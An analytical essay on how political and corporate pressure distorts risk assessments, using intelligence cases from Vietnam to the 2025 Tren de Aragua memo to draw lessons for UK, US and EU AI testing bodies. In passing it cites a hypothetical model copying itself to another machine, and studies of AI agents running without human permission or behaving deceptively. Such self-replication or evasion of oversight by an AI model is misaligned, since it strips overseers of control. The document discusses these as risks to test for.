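# Lessons from intelligence politicization for the independence of government AI risk assessments

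## What politicization means, and which government bodies assess AI risk

Since 2023 a number of governments have hired scientists to test artificial intelligence models and report on the dangers they pose. Britain and the United States each have an institute that does this, the European Union has an office with legal powers over the companies that build the models, and two international groups of experts summarise the science for governments. Their findings can embarrass a government that has promised growth from AI, or prevent a company from launching a product. People with a stake in the findings therefore have a reason to influence them.

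Intelligence agencies have faced this difficulty for much longer. They too work for politicians whose plans their findings may upset, and reason from incomplete evidence about dangers that may never materialise. Scholars and former officials have written a great deal about how political interests distort intelligence assessments, a problem usually called politicization.

### Three forms of politicization

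Politicization means distorting an assessment, or its public use, to suit a policy or an interest. Pillar, who had worked at the CIA for 28 years, defines it similarly in *The Perils of Politicization* (2010) as compromising the objectivity of intelligence, or of how people use it, for policy or political ends. The distortion may overstate or understate a danger, and it can come from superiors, from the analysts themselves, or from someone who quotes a sound assessment selectively.

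Pillar thinks open pressure, such as a minister shouting at an analyst, is uncommon and seldom effective, because it is so plainly improper that the analyst knows how to resist. More often, analysts learn from speeches and meetings what their superiors would like to hear, and those superiors control access, careers and praise. On most questions that reach an intelligence service, the evidence is too thin to strongly support any one answer, so even a faint awareness of the preferred answer can sway their judgment. Managers add to the effect when they ask tougher questions about unwelcome drafts than about welcome ones. Analysts who notice this soften the next draft or write about something else.

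Pillar adds that most intelligence judgments are matters of degree, and slight pressure shifts them slightly. The same is true of AI testing. Deciding whether a model gives "some" or "substantial" help to a novice who wants to make a pathogen leaves plenty of room for judgment. Presentation leaves even more, since "true, with three exceptions" and "false, with three exceptions" may describe the same result. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal's list of types of politicization, which appears in War on the Rocks, also includes using procedural rules to steer what analysts produce, which doesn't require anyone to change the text.

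Analysts can also slant an assessment to fit their own opinions. Pillar expects this to be rarer, since objectivity is part of how intelligence officers see themselves and slanting their work would be self-destructive. Warner (2019), in *Politicization and Advantage*, finds this argument unconvincing because pressure from above is also risky and self-defeating, yet it still happens. He cites an official CIA history of Vietnam-era estimates, which says some analysts were determined not to give the military an excuse to widen the war. Warner concludes that nobody knows how common the practice is. Nobody knows how common it is in AI bodies either, and they recruit from AI companies and safety research, where strong views about the technology are normal.

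In the remaining form of politicization, the assessment is sound, but a politician later repeats the convenient part and omits the rest. Pillar acknowledges that some writers would reserve the word "politicization" for slanted judgments. The wider usage is more helpful here because a parliament that hears only the convenient part is equally misinformed whether the distortion happened before or after the analysts finished their work.

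Both supporters and opponents of a policy can quote selectively, and Warner points out that the accusation of politicization is itself a useful weapon. George Croner, a former National Security Agency lawyer, gives an example in *The Trump administration’s bias is polluting the integrity of the intelligence community*, an opinion piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that is strongly hostile to that administration. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed two senior members of the National Intelligence Council after a declassified memorandum contradicted the administration's grounds for deporting Venezuelans. Croner regards the dismissals as an attack on apolitical analysis, while Gabbard's office described them as part of an effort to end the "politicization of the intelligence community". Because both sides use the same word, a definition is of little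 use without a test that does not depend on who is complaining.

### Telling it apart from error, disagreement and direction

A workable test is to ask whether the assessment, or the public account of it, would have read differently if the people with an interest in it had wanted something else. Pillar explains that this test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what an intelligence service would have written in a different political climate. Very few instances of politicization can therefore be proven, but the test at least shows what to look for.

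Politicization is different from honest error. An assessment can be wrong even though nobody distorted it, and a distorted one can turn out to be right by luck, so a failed forecast is weak evidence of politicization. Records of how the draft changed, who asked for the changes and what reasons they gave are much better evidence.

A leader who reads an assessment and decides against it has not politicized it either. Michael Handel, in a passage that opens World Politics Review's *The Recent Past and Future of Intelligence Politicization*, contrasts the statesman who listens to his advisers and then overrules them with the one who uses his authority to receive only agreeable information. Pillar goes further and holds that policymakers are obliged to do their own analysis. Ordinary contact between agencies and policymakers isn't politicization either. Joshua Rovner, who studies relations between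 intelligence and policy, argues in SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence* that agencies must work closely with policymakers to be useful, and that calling this politicization makes the word meaningless.

Direction about which topics to study is the hardest of these to classify. No body can study everything, and elected leaders may properly say what they need to know. Pillar counts repeated requests as politicization when they aim to produce material for a conclusion already chosen. Even if each answer is scrupulous, the reports as a whole are lopsided, and their number makes the conclusion seem credible, perhaps even to the leader who requested them.

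Three invented cases show how this works out in practice.

Suppose a government institute finds that a new model gives a novice real help in planning a cyberattack. The minister, who has a trade announcement the following week, asks for a second look. The team reruns the tests, gets the same result and submits the report unchanged. This is not politicization, even if the minister hoped for a different answer, and the finding is now firmer. But if the minister orders second looks only at alarming results, the reruns will catch mistakes that exaggerate danger but not those that conceal it. The institute's findings will then become biased towards reassurance, even if every rerun is honest.

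A team leader at another institute believes that AI companies are heading for disaster. In three of forty trials, a model copies itself to a second machine, each time with a safeguard switched off. She opens her summary with the three successes and mentions the disabled safeguard only in an annex. Every number is correct and nobody asked her to slant the summary, but she has biased the assessment. A colleague who hoped for a job at the company and put the three successes in the annex would have biased it in the other direction.

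Suppose a health minister reads in a test report that a model's safeguards fail under determined attack, but approves it for hospitals because she thinks the benefits outweigh the risk. That decision is hers to make. But she politicizes the report if she then tells parliament only that the testers "found no harm in ordinary use", even though that sentence is true and appears in the report.

### Independence on paper and in practice

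An assessing body has analytic independence if it can reach and report findings that its superiors or funders do not want. In its *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, forbids judgments swayed "by the force of preference for a particular policy". It also provides for an ombuds, a senior official with no other post in the office, to whom analysts can complain of politicization in confidence. Analysts at other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first.

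Analytic independence does not include the power to decide policy. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. A body can therefore be fully independent without any powers, and the power to impose heavy fines does not prevent a regulator from being controlled by a minister.

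Economists who study central banks distinguish legal independence, which the founding text guarantees, from actual independence, which is how politicians treat the bank in practice. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) gives two reasons for the distinction. Laws cannot foresee every conflict, so tradition or power politics fills the gaps, and practice may depart from the law even where it is explicit. The study scored the charters of central banks in up to 72 countries. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often the governor changed was a better predictor of inflation.

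Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied regulatory agencies in seventeen Western European countries, using two proxies for actual independence. The first is the share of changes of government followed within six months by a change of agency head. The second is turnover, calculated as one divided by the average tenure in years, so an average tenure of four years gives a score of 0.25. They found that legal independence mattered a good deal, as did the strength of the rule of law and the number of political actors whose consent a government needs before it can punish or reward an agency. An agency can also be more independent in practice than in law, because drafters in Commonwealth countries often give ministers sweeping powers that nobody expects them to use. Turnover is a rough measure, since a head may stay in office because politicians respect her or because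 she never gives them any trouble.

Congress has required since 1992 that US intelligence analysis be objective and "independent of political considerations". That requirement was still in force when Curlee (2026), a former intelligence official, wrote in *What They Want to Hear* that analysts were learning to keep quiet because of firings and withdrawn security clearances.

### The bodies that assess AI risk

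The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, studies the risks of advanced AI and tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Much of this work is pre-deployment evaluation, or testing before public release, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute describes its task as equipping governments with scientific understanding, so ministers are its first audience, though it also publishes much of its work. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, whose office released the letter the next day. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods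 have "significant limitations". The institute has no power to compel companies, which give it access to their models voluntarily. The Commons committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute and later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISSI tests models and develops ways of measuring them for federal agencies and, until recently, for the public. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The report also found that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and that its officials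 had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some work still appears through partners. The company Scale released a test of chemistry risks in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Like AISI, CAISSI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

Unlike the other bodies, the EU AI Office can compel companies to cooperate. It is part of the European Commission and supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office and can send it a qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. The panel cannot penalise companies itself, and the Commission decides how to respond to an alert.

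Two international efforts publish assessments of AI but have no power to act on them. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the research on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and is written for policymakers worldwide, but it does not recommend particular policies. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence for the UN's member states.

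Intelligence services now also assess AI as part of their ordinary work. In his public threat update in October 2026, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, described rogue actors' interest in AI for planning attacks and for biological weapons. Most such assessments stay classified and go to ministers, officials and military commanders. The most formal kind in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the intelligence agencies that records their confidence and their dissents. The services have legal powers to collect information, but their assessments don't oblige governments to act or companies to change their models.

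These bodies differ most in their mandate, placement, publication and staffing, and each of these features gives politicians or companies a different way to distort a finding. The mandate sets out which questions a body must or may answer, and a risk outside it may never be tested. Placement is where the body sits in government and whom its head reports to. Publication concerns who decides whether, when and in what form a finding is released. Staffing concerns who appoints the people who write the findings and who can dismiss them.

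## How political pressure has changed intelligence assessments

Political distortion of intelligence is best documented in the United States, because Congress, inspectors general and journalists have repeatedly made drafts, cables and emails public. Official inquiries have often found that an assessment was slanted or badly flawed without finding anyone who ordered the slant. People still disagree about how to explain this.

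### Five cases between 1967 and 2017

In 1967 the American command in Vietnam was telling the public that it was wearing the enemy down. Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst working from captured documents, thought the enemy had at least 500,000 people, while the military counted fewer than 300,000. In September George Carver, who was negotiating a joint figure for the CIA, cabled from Saigon that General William Westmoreland seemed to have ordered, in effect, that the total must not exceed 300,000. The CIA gave way, and the November estimate left out part-time village militias, which kept the total low. A House committee under Otis Pike heard Adams testify in 1975 and concluded that official pressure for signs of progress had reinforced mistaken assessments. Westmoreland denied deceiving anyone and argued that the militias were not a real fighting force. He sued CBS over a documentary on the affair,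 then dropped the suit in 1985 before the jury decided. Whether to count the militias was a fair question, but anyone who fixes a ceiling in advance is answering it without looking at the evidence. Curlee, like Pillar, thinks such open manipulation is probably rare.

By the mid-1970s many conservatives thought the CIA was too relaxed about Soviet nuclear forces. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, let panels of outsiders, known as Team B, review the same secret evidence the agency had used. The members of the panel on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, were chosen because they took a darker view than the CIA. They concluded that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. They found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that one might already be in service. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported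 in 1978 that picking members with a single outlook had made the exercise less useful. Pipes replied that the panel existed to argue the opposing case. That is a reasonable defence of an adversarial review if readers know that the reviewers were chosen to argue one side.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies wrote an estimate in under three weeks that wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The public version removed much of the doubt. The secret text read "we judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the public one stated this as fact. The public version mentioned that "some" specialists doubted that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, but not that the doubters included the Energy Department, where the government's centrifuge experts worked. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found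 most of the main judgments overstated or unsupported, and criticised the missing caveats. It found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. Three Democratic members disputed this, as does Rovner (2012), who blames policy pressure and "a complete collapse in intelligence-policy relations". Curlee adds that the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans sent raw reports to senior officials outside the normal channels, so that they could bypass the analysts. Part of the error can be explained without political pressure, because analysts had little new information after UN inspectors left in 1998 and reasoned from Saddam Hussein's past behaviour.

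In December 2007 the agencies published the main judgments of an estimate on Iran, which opened by stating with high confidence that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The finding undercut President Bush's warnings about the danger from Iran. John Bolton, his former ambassador to the UN, accused its drafters of pursuing their own policy. Henry Kissinger and others objected that the opening sentence referred only to weapons design and secret enrichment, as a footnote explained, while Iran was still enriching uranium openly. Some Republicans wanted a commission to review the estimate, but Congress never created one. Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence at the time, later conceded that he would have presented the findings differently. International inspectors concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until 2003, with some scattered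 work afterwards. Their conclusion supports the estimate's main judgment, but the critics had a point about the order in which the estimate presented its findings.

In 2015 some fifty analysts at US Central Command, which was running the war against Islamic State, backed complaints that their superiors were rewriting reports to make the campaign look more successful. A task force of House Republicans reported in 2016 that the command had been more optimistic than events justified. The task force cited a survey in which 40% of the command's analysts said they had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence in the past year. In 2017 the Pentagon's inspector general found no falsification and did not substantiate the charge of deliberate distortion, but he said poor leadership had led many analysts to believe the charge. Democrats on the House intelligence committee stressed that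 nobody had found any White House pressure.

In the 1980s, CIA analysts accused Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director, of returning drafts until they matched his hawkish views. Gates maintained that he was correcting sloppy work. Outsiders find such disputes hard to judge because a demanding editor and a biased one make many of the same changes. They could tell the two apart only by examining the drafts, if someone had kept them.

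### The Tren de Aragua memo

Two intelligence officials lost their jobs in a 2025 case that began with an ordinary request. In late January Stephen Miller, President Trump's homeland security adviser, asked whether Venezuela's government was directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua to operate in the United States. The question went to the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the intelligence agencies. Curlee, who passed the question on as a White House official, recalls that it matched the condition for using the Alien Enemies Act almost word for word. This 1798 law allows the government to remove citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it.

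The National Intelligence Council concluded on 26 February 2025 that Venezuela's government did not control the gang Tren de Aragua. The FBI partly dissented, believing that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members to migrate and using them as proxies. It based this largely on interviews with detained migrants, which the other agencies discounted because the migrants had reasons to incriminate the regime. The FBI had taken a similar position before the political row, in a January memo that later appeared in the Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S., FBI warned* (2025). On 15 March Trump proclaimed that the gang was acting at the direction of the Venezuelan regime, and used the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport alleged members.

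At first, the White House went ahead without the council's support. The known demands for changes began after the New York Times revealed the contradiction on 20 March. Its reporters Savage, Barnes and Haberman reconstructed what followed from people who had seen the emails. On 24 March Joe Kent, chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the council to "rethink" its work and, by the end of the week, produce a new assessment reflecting "basic common sense". In the same message he seemed to concede that Venezuela might not be directing the gang. On 3 April he asked for rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. He also asked for more about the Biden administration's border policies, adding that some people might consider this political but that it was not.

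Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, accepted some of the edits. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, the 7 April version had softer language but kept the original judgment that the regime "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. Kent was pleased with it and ordered its declassification. On 5 May his office released it in response to a records request from the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2025).

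Emily Harding, a former intelligence official, gives two readings of Kent's request in CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*. He may have wanted to make the memo fit the president's policy, or to have it cover interviews with migrants conducted since February. Kent's defenders offer roughly the second explanation, and a spokesperson for Gabbard's office called the story about the emails "false and fabricated". If the emails are genuine, the second explanation is hard to defend. New interviews might justify reviewing the memo, but they do not explain why it had to protect Gabbard and the president, or why it needed more about Biden.

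The government's public account departed much further from the evidence than the memo did. Gabbard's office announced that it "fully supports the assessment" that the gang was acting with the regime's support, according to the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence memo disputes Trump claim that Tren de Aragua is coordinating*. In court, government lawyers relied heavily on an FBI report, which was an honest dissent, and did not submit the council's memo, which gave the contrary view of most agencies. Lawyers for the Venezuelans complained of this in the ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025) and asked the judges to consider the memo as well.

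A week after the memo's release, Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years' experience. *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (Klepper, 2025) reported that her office said the two were dismissed because they opposed Trump, but gave no examples. Her office also argued that the council itself had been politicized. HSToday's *Gabbard Fires 'Deep State' Heads of National Intelligence Council* reported that officials told Fox News that whistleblowers considered the pair "radically opposed to Trump" and that Gabbard was moving the council into her own offices to prevent further slanting. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that without evidence the workforce could only conclude that jobs now depended on agreeing with the president. Harding finds the accusation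 against the two "extremely difficult to believe".

The public record doesn't show what Collins and Langan-Riekhof privately thought of Trump, but their memo is better evidence of whether they meant to embarrass him than their opinions would be. It set out the contrary intelligence, explained over half a page how analysts had weighed the law enforcement sources, and listed developments that would change their minds. Analysts trying to embarrass the president would have had little reason to include any of this, or to accept Kent's edits.

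The council has since shrunk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about twenty of its people had left or lost their posts, including senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe, and that the official who effectively led it was on leave. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, denied that there were mass firings and called the reductions a step in the right direction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) notes that many Republicans and some former intelligence officials have long considered the parent office too large. The cuts therefore aren't all punishment for one memo, but they leave far fewer people to write future assessments.

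### When leaders apply pressure

Leaders can ignore intelligence they dislike, so it is puzzling that they ever bother to change it. Rovner's explanation, which he calls the oversell model, is that leaders politicize intelligence only when two conditions hold. The leader must have publicly committed to a policy, and must face at least one critical constituency, meaning a domestic group able to wreck the policy or the leader's career. Voters, the legislature, the leader's own party and single-issue campaigns can all be critical constituencies.

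The two conditions work together. A leader who has made a public commitment would suffer politically if he backed down, so he tries to win over doubters by showing that experts agree with him. Intelligence agencies are especially persuasive because they have secret information and a reputation for objectivity. If they openly disagree with him, the doubters gain a powerful argument, which gives him a reason to pressure the agencies. If nobody important objects to his policy, it is easier to ignore an unwelcome report.

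Vietnam fits Rovner's theory well. In 1964 CIA analysts doubted that losing South Vietnam would quickly bring down its neighbours, and the Johnson administration ignored them. By 1967 the war was the country's main controversy and Johnson had staked his presidency on progress, so the administration had a reason to dispute estimates of enemy strength. Iraq also fits, since Bush needed support from Congress and the public in the autumn of 2002. But Rovner developed his theory partly from these episodes, so they are not independent tests of it.

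Team B fits Rovner's account less well. President Ford had publicly committed to better relations with Moscow, and the panel attacked the assumptions behind that policy. The episode makes sense if Ford's administration was trying to placate conservatives in his own party, who were then backing Ronald Reagan against him, but in that case the pressure served the critics' position instead of the leader's. Central Command also fits poorly, because the alleged distortion came from officers in the middle of the hierarchy. In Iran's case, both conditions were present in 2007 and the unwelcome judgment still appeared. This is consistent with Rovner's account, since he describes when pressure becomes likely and does not claim that it always succeeds. The agencies had just been through the Iraq inquiries, and everyone involved knew how damaging another scandal would be.

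The Tren de Aragua case supports the theory best, because the order of events is known and Rovner could not have used it to build his model. The White House tolerated a contrary memo for more than three weeks while it was secret. Pressure followed within days of publication, once the president had signed his proclamation and faced judges who could stop the deportations. Courts meet Rovner's definition of a constituency, although he does not list them. If he is right, the riskiest time for an AI institute is after a minister has made a public promise about AI that opponents could still defeat. Before such a promise, an unwelcome finding is more likely to go unread.

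### Bias among the analysts

Gabbard's complaint about the council is part of a larger argument that the main source of bias lies inside the agencies. John Gentry, a former CIA analyst who now teaches intelligence studies, makes this argument in an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank. He contends that Presidents Obama and Biden changed the culture of the agencies through diversity, equity and inclusion policies, which agency heads wrote into performance ratings and enforced through special offices. He says officers who disagreed learned to be careful about what they said, while others leaked against Trump between 2016 and 2021 and again in 2025. Much of the essay is polemical, but the mechanism is plausible, because analysts who want promotion can learn to favor views their colleagues consider respectable, just as they can learn to favor what a president wants to hear.

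Gentry admits that he has less information about how any of this affected the assessments themselves. His one clear example is Obama's insistence that officials call al-Qaeda's terrorism "violent extremism" and not mention possible connections to Islam. Since the president imposed this vocabulary on analysts, the example illustrates political pressure at least as well as it illustrates analysts' own bias. Gentry believes there must be other examples, but that people who share a bias mistake it for the truth. He may be right, but the same reasoning could be used to dismiss almost any evidence against his claim.

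Better evidence for his side comes from an internal inquiry that he does not mention there. Barry Zulauf, then the intelligence agencies' ombudsman, examined their work on foreign interference in the 2020 election and reported to the Senate committee in January 2021. He found that some analysts working on China had been reluctant to put their findings forward because they did not want to support administration policies they disagreed with. He also found that the China and Russia analysts had used different standards for what counted as interference. But Zulauf also reported complaints from Russia analysts who thought that political appointees had altered or held back their work.

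Those who reply to the charge of internal bias do not usually deny that it happens. Rovner counts it as politicization but concentrates on policymakers because they have more power over analysts than analysts have over them. The long dispute about Russia's role in the 2016 election gives this focus some support. In 2025 the CIA reviewed the original assessment and found several faults: a rushed timetable, too little information sharing, and agency leaders' decision to include the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports about Trump, over the objections of senior analysts. Gabbard's office went much further, calling the whole assessment "manufactured" in ODNI's *Russia Hoax Whistleblower Threatened, Multiple Attempts to Report Wrongdoing Were Ignored*. Curlee answers that the Senate committee had examined the assessment and upheld it with support from both parties.

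Gentry's argument matters for AI bodies even if he has exaggerated the problem in intelligence. Zulauf's China analysts held back a finding because they feared what an administration would do with it. They did not need to invent anything, so a tester who distrusts a government's plans for AI could easily do the same.

### Standards, dissent and the ombudsman

After the Iraq estimate, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring common standards of analysis, and the agencies adopted them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203, the *Analytic Standards*. These require analysts to keep policy preferences out of their judgments, explain their sources and assumptions, state their uncertainty and consider alternatives. The council's 2025 memo shows how the rules can help, because it recorded the FBI's dissent and the reasons for rejecting it. Kent therefore could not plausibly claim that the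 council had ignored the contrary evidence, and outsiders could judge the dispute once the memo was public.

The directive does less to restrain people who don't write assessments. Curlee points out that it binds analysts but not the leaders who bury or withdraw their work. The CIA's director cited it when he retracted 19 finished reports, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, for failing to meet standards of objectivity. Curlee says he gave no evidence that they had failed to. In July 2026 the White House released raw reports about China and the 2020 election to support claims that the agencies had rejected in their finished analysis. The directive could not prevent this, because nobody had to change the analysis.

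Tompkins (2025), in *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence*, reaches a similar view without taking sides in the current disputes. Tompkins, an intelligence official at the federal energy regulator, thinks the standards work against unconscious bias but were never enough to stop deliberate political bias. As an informal check, he suggests reading fifteen years of the agencies' annual threat assessments, in which the prominence of climate change and immigration varies with what the government of the day wants to hear. He considers some of this proper, because leaders may set priorities. His remedy is to publish more of the analysts' reasoning, including the evidence for conclusions they reject. He accepts that partisans would quote the weak parts, but argues that it is better if they find them alongside an explanation.

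Recorded dissent has a mixed history. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau recorded that it saw no convincing case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It was right, and its dissent later helped investigators show what the agencies had known. The dissent did not stop the war, partly because the full text was secret. In 2025 the dissent supported the government's position and gave its lawyers an argument. Dissents are therefore more reliable as a record of what agencies believed than as a safeguard against bad decisions. They also depend on analysts being willing to write them, and Just Security warns that if analysts grow afraid, dissenting footnotes will disappear and the assessments will look like consensus.

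The report by Zulauf, the ombudsman, is a rare case of an official investigator finding fault with both analysts and their superiors. It followed years of arguments about election intelligence, including a dispute over an estimate on Russia's view of Trump. After Dan Coats left as Director of National Intelligence in 2019, someone replaced a pointed judgment with vaguer wording, according to press reports summarised by HuffPost. Zulauf could report such changes but not undo them, and his report came two months after the election.

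Curlee also objects that the ombudsman works for the director, whose conduct may be the subject of the complaint. She wants Congress to give the post the protections of an inspector general and direct access to the oversight committees. Gabbard's office, for its part, maintains that a whistleblower took concerns about the 2016 election assessment to more than a dozen offices over six years without result. The two sides agree on little else, so their shared distrust of complaint channels deserves some weight.

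Safeguards for the text of an assessment do little to protect the analysts who write it. Senator Mark Warner, the Senate committee's leading Democrat, told colleagues that the administration had removed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after his analysts contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. He added that Gabbard had revoked at least 37 security clearances, the Augusta Free Press reported. By Curlee's account, analysts learned from these firings and revocations to keep quiet. The administration says its actions are ending the misuse of intelligence.

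### The mechanisms and their cases

- Officials fix the answer, or a limit on it, before the analysis is finished. In Vietnam in 1967 the limit was 300,000, and the negotiators met it by changing whom they counted.
- Whoever appoints the assessors picks people who already hold the desired view, as with Team B in 1976.
- The public version loses its caveats, as happened with the Iraq estimate in 2002.
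- Officials go around the analysts and use raw reports, as the Office of Special Plans did before the Iraq war and the White House did in 2026.
- Opponents of a published finding attack its authors' motives. This happened over Iran in 2007, when the wording of the first sentence made their task easier.
- Superiors edit drafts in one direction. The analysts at Central Command alleged this in 2015, and the inspector general did not substantiate it.
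- A superior orders a rewrite for political reasons, as Kent's emails indicate he did in 2025. The main judgment survived.
- The government presents a minority view as if it were the assessment, as its lawyers did with the FBI's report on Tren de Aragua.
- Leaders punish the authors afterwards, which is how Himes and Curlee interpret the dismissals of Collins and Langan-Riekhof. Gabbard's office disputes this.
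- Analysts withhold or soften a finding because they dislike the policy it would help. Zulauf found this among some of the analysts working on China in 2020.

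## Dependence on the companies being assessed

In all the intelligence cases, the pressure came from the analysts' own side. The foreign governments and armies under study hid what they could, but they had no say in who saw the evidence or what went into the report. AI companies can influence their assessors much more directly, because they decide whether to grant access to their models, lobby the governments the assessors work for, and hire the assessors' staff.

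Economists and political scientists call the resulting danger regulatory capture, in which a body gradually comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that AI evaluation is vulnerable to capture because it relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Those companies largely control what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns.

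### How far the intelligence record applies

The comparison between intelligence agencies and AI institutes assumes that people with power over an assessing body often want a particular answer. This applies even more to an AI institute than to a spy agency, because the institute has to deal with companies as well as ministers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for everyone. Rovner's two conditions for political pressure, a public commitment and an audience able to wreck it, fit a company before a share sale quite well. But ministers and companies sometimes want different answers, and an institute may then be able to rely on one for support against the other.

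The argument also requires these people to have a way to get the answer they want. Intelligence chiefs have used promotions, edits and control over publication, and ministers can do the same to an AI institute. A company can act earlier, by withholding the evidence. An army has to hide its missiles from satellites and informants, but a company can decline to hand over a model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this to the British institute in September. On the day of the report, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to a different organisation, which had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic may have had good reasons for its choice, but it was able to choose its examiner, which the target of an intelligence agency cannot do.

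The intelligence record offers AI testers useful warnings, but its remedies apply less well to them. Analytic standards, recorded dissents and ombudsmen deal with an assessor's colleagues and superiors, and they put no obligation on a company. A tester can't write a useful dissent about a model she never saw. AI bodies therefore need a secure right to examine companies' models, something intelligence agencies have never had to negotiate with their targets.

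Finally, the argument assumes that the evidence is too weak to settle most questions, which lets preferences influence the answer. This is less of a problem for AI assessors. Nobody could rerun the 1967 count of Vietnamese militias, but a tester can give the same model the same task a hundred times, and other people can test the model too once it is on sale. If a ministry softened a finding about a released model, a university laboratory could contradict it within weeks. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and skilled evaluators matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

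Repetition has limits, however. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends automated and reproducible audits wherever feasible, but warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. Outsiders who test only the public product also can't tell whether the company softened or withheld its own bad results. They can check least when a company uses a model internally before releasing it, which is also when a misbehaving model might first do damage.

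### How a voluntary testing agreement works

The US AI Safety Institute made its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older two to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let the institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate models before and after release and do related research. The two older ones are memoranda of understanding, which courts usually cannot enforce. Their renegotiation shows that a new administration can also change the terms.

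Companies usually grant deep access through one-off contracts, and Brundage and colleagues found that the public rarely sees the terms. The fullest description of such an arrangement is in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models. The report covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR isn't a government body, but it works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office, and like government assessors, it needs a company's consent.

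An agreement of this kind depends on what the company is willing to show. In the pilot, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before answering, and private information about how it used and monitored them. This was unusually generous. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by the American policy researchers Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes the usual access as one release at a time, at the company's discretion and under a non-disclosure agreement.

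The testers then have to work quickly. METR's assessment window lasted a month, and Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers demanding "razor-thin" turnaround times. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, considers this too late, because the model may already have caused harm inside the company and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. A late test is also awkward for the tester, since an alarming result would disrupt a planned launch.

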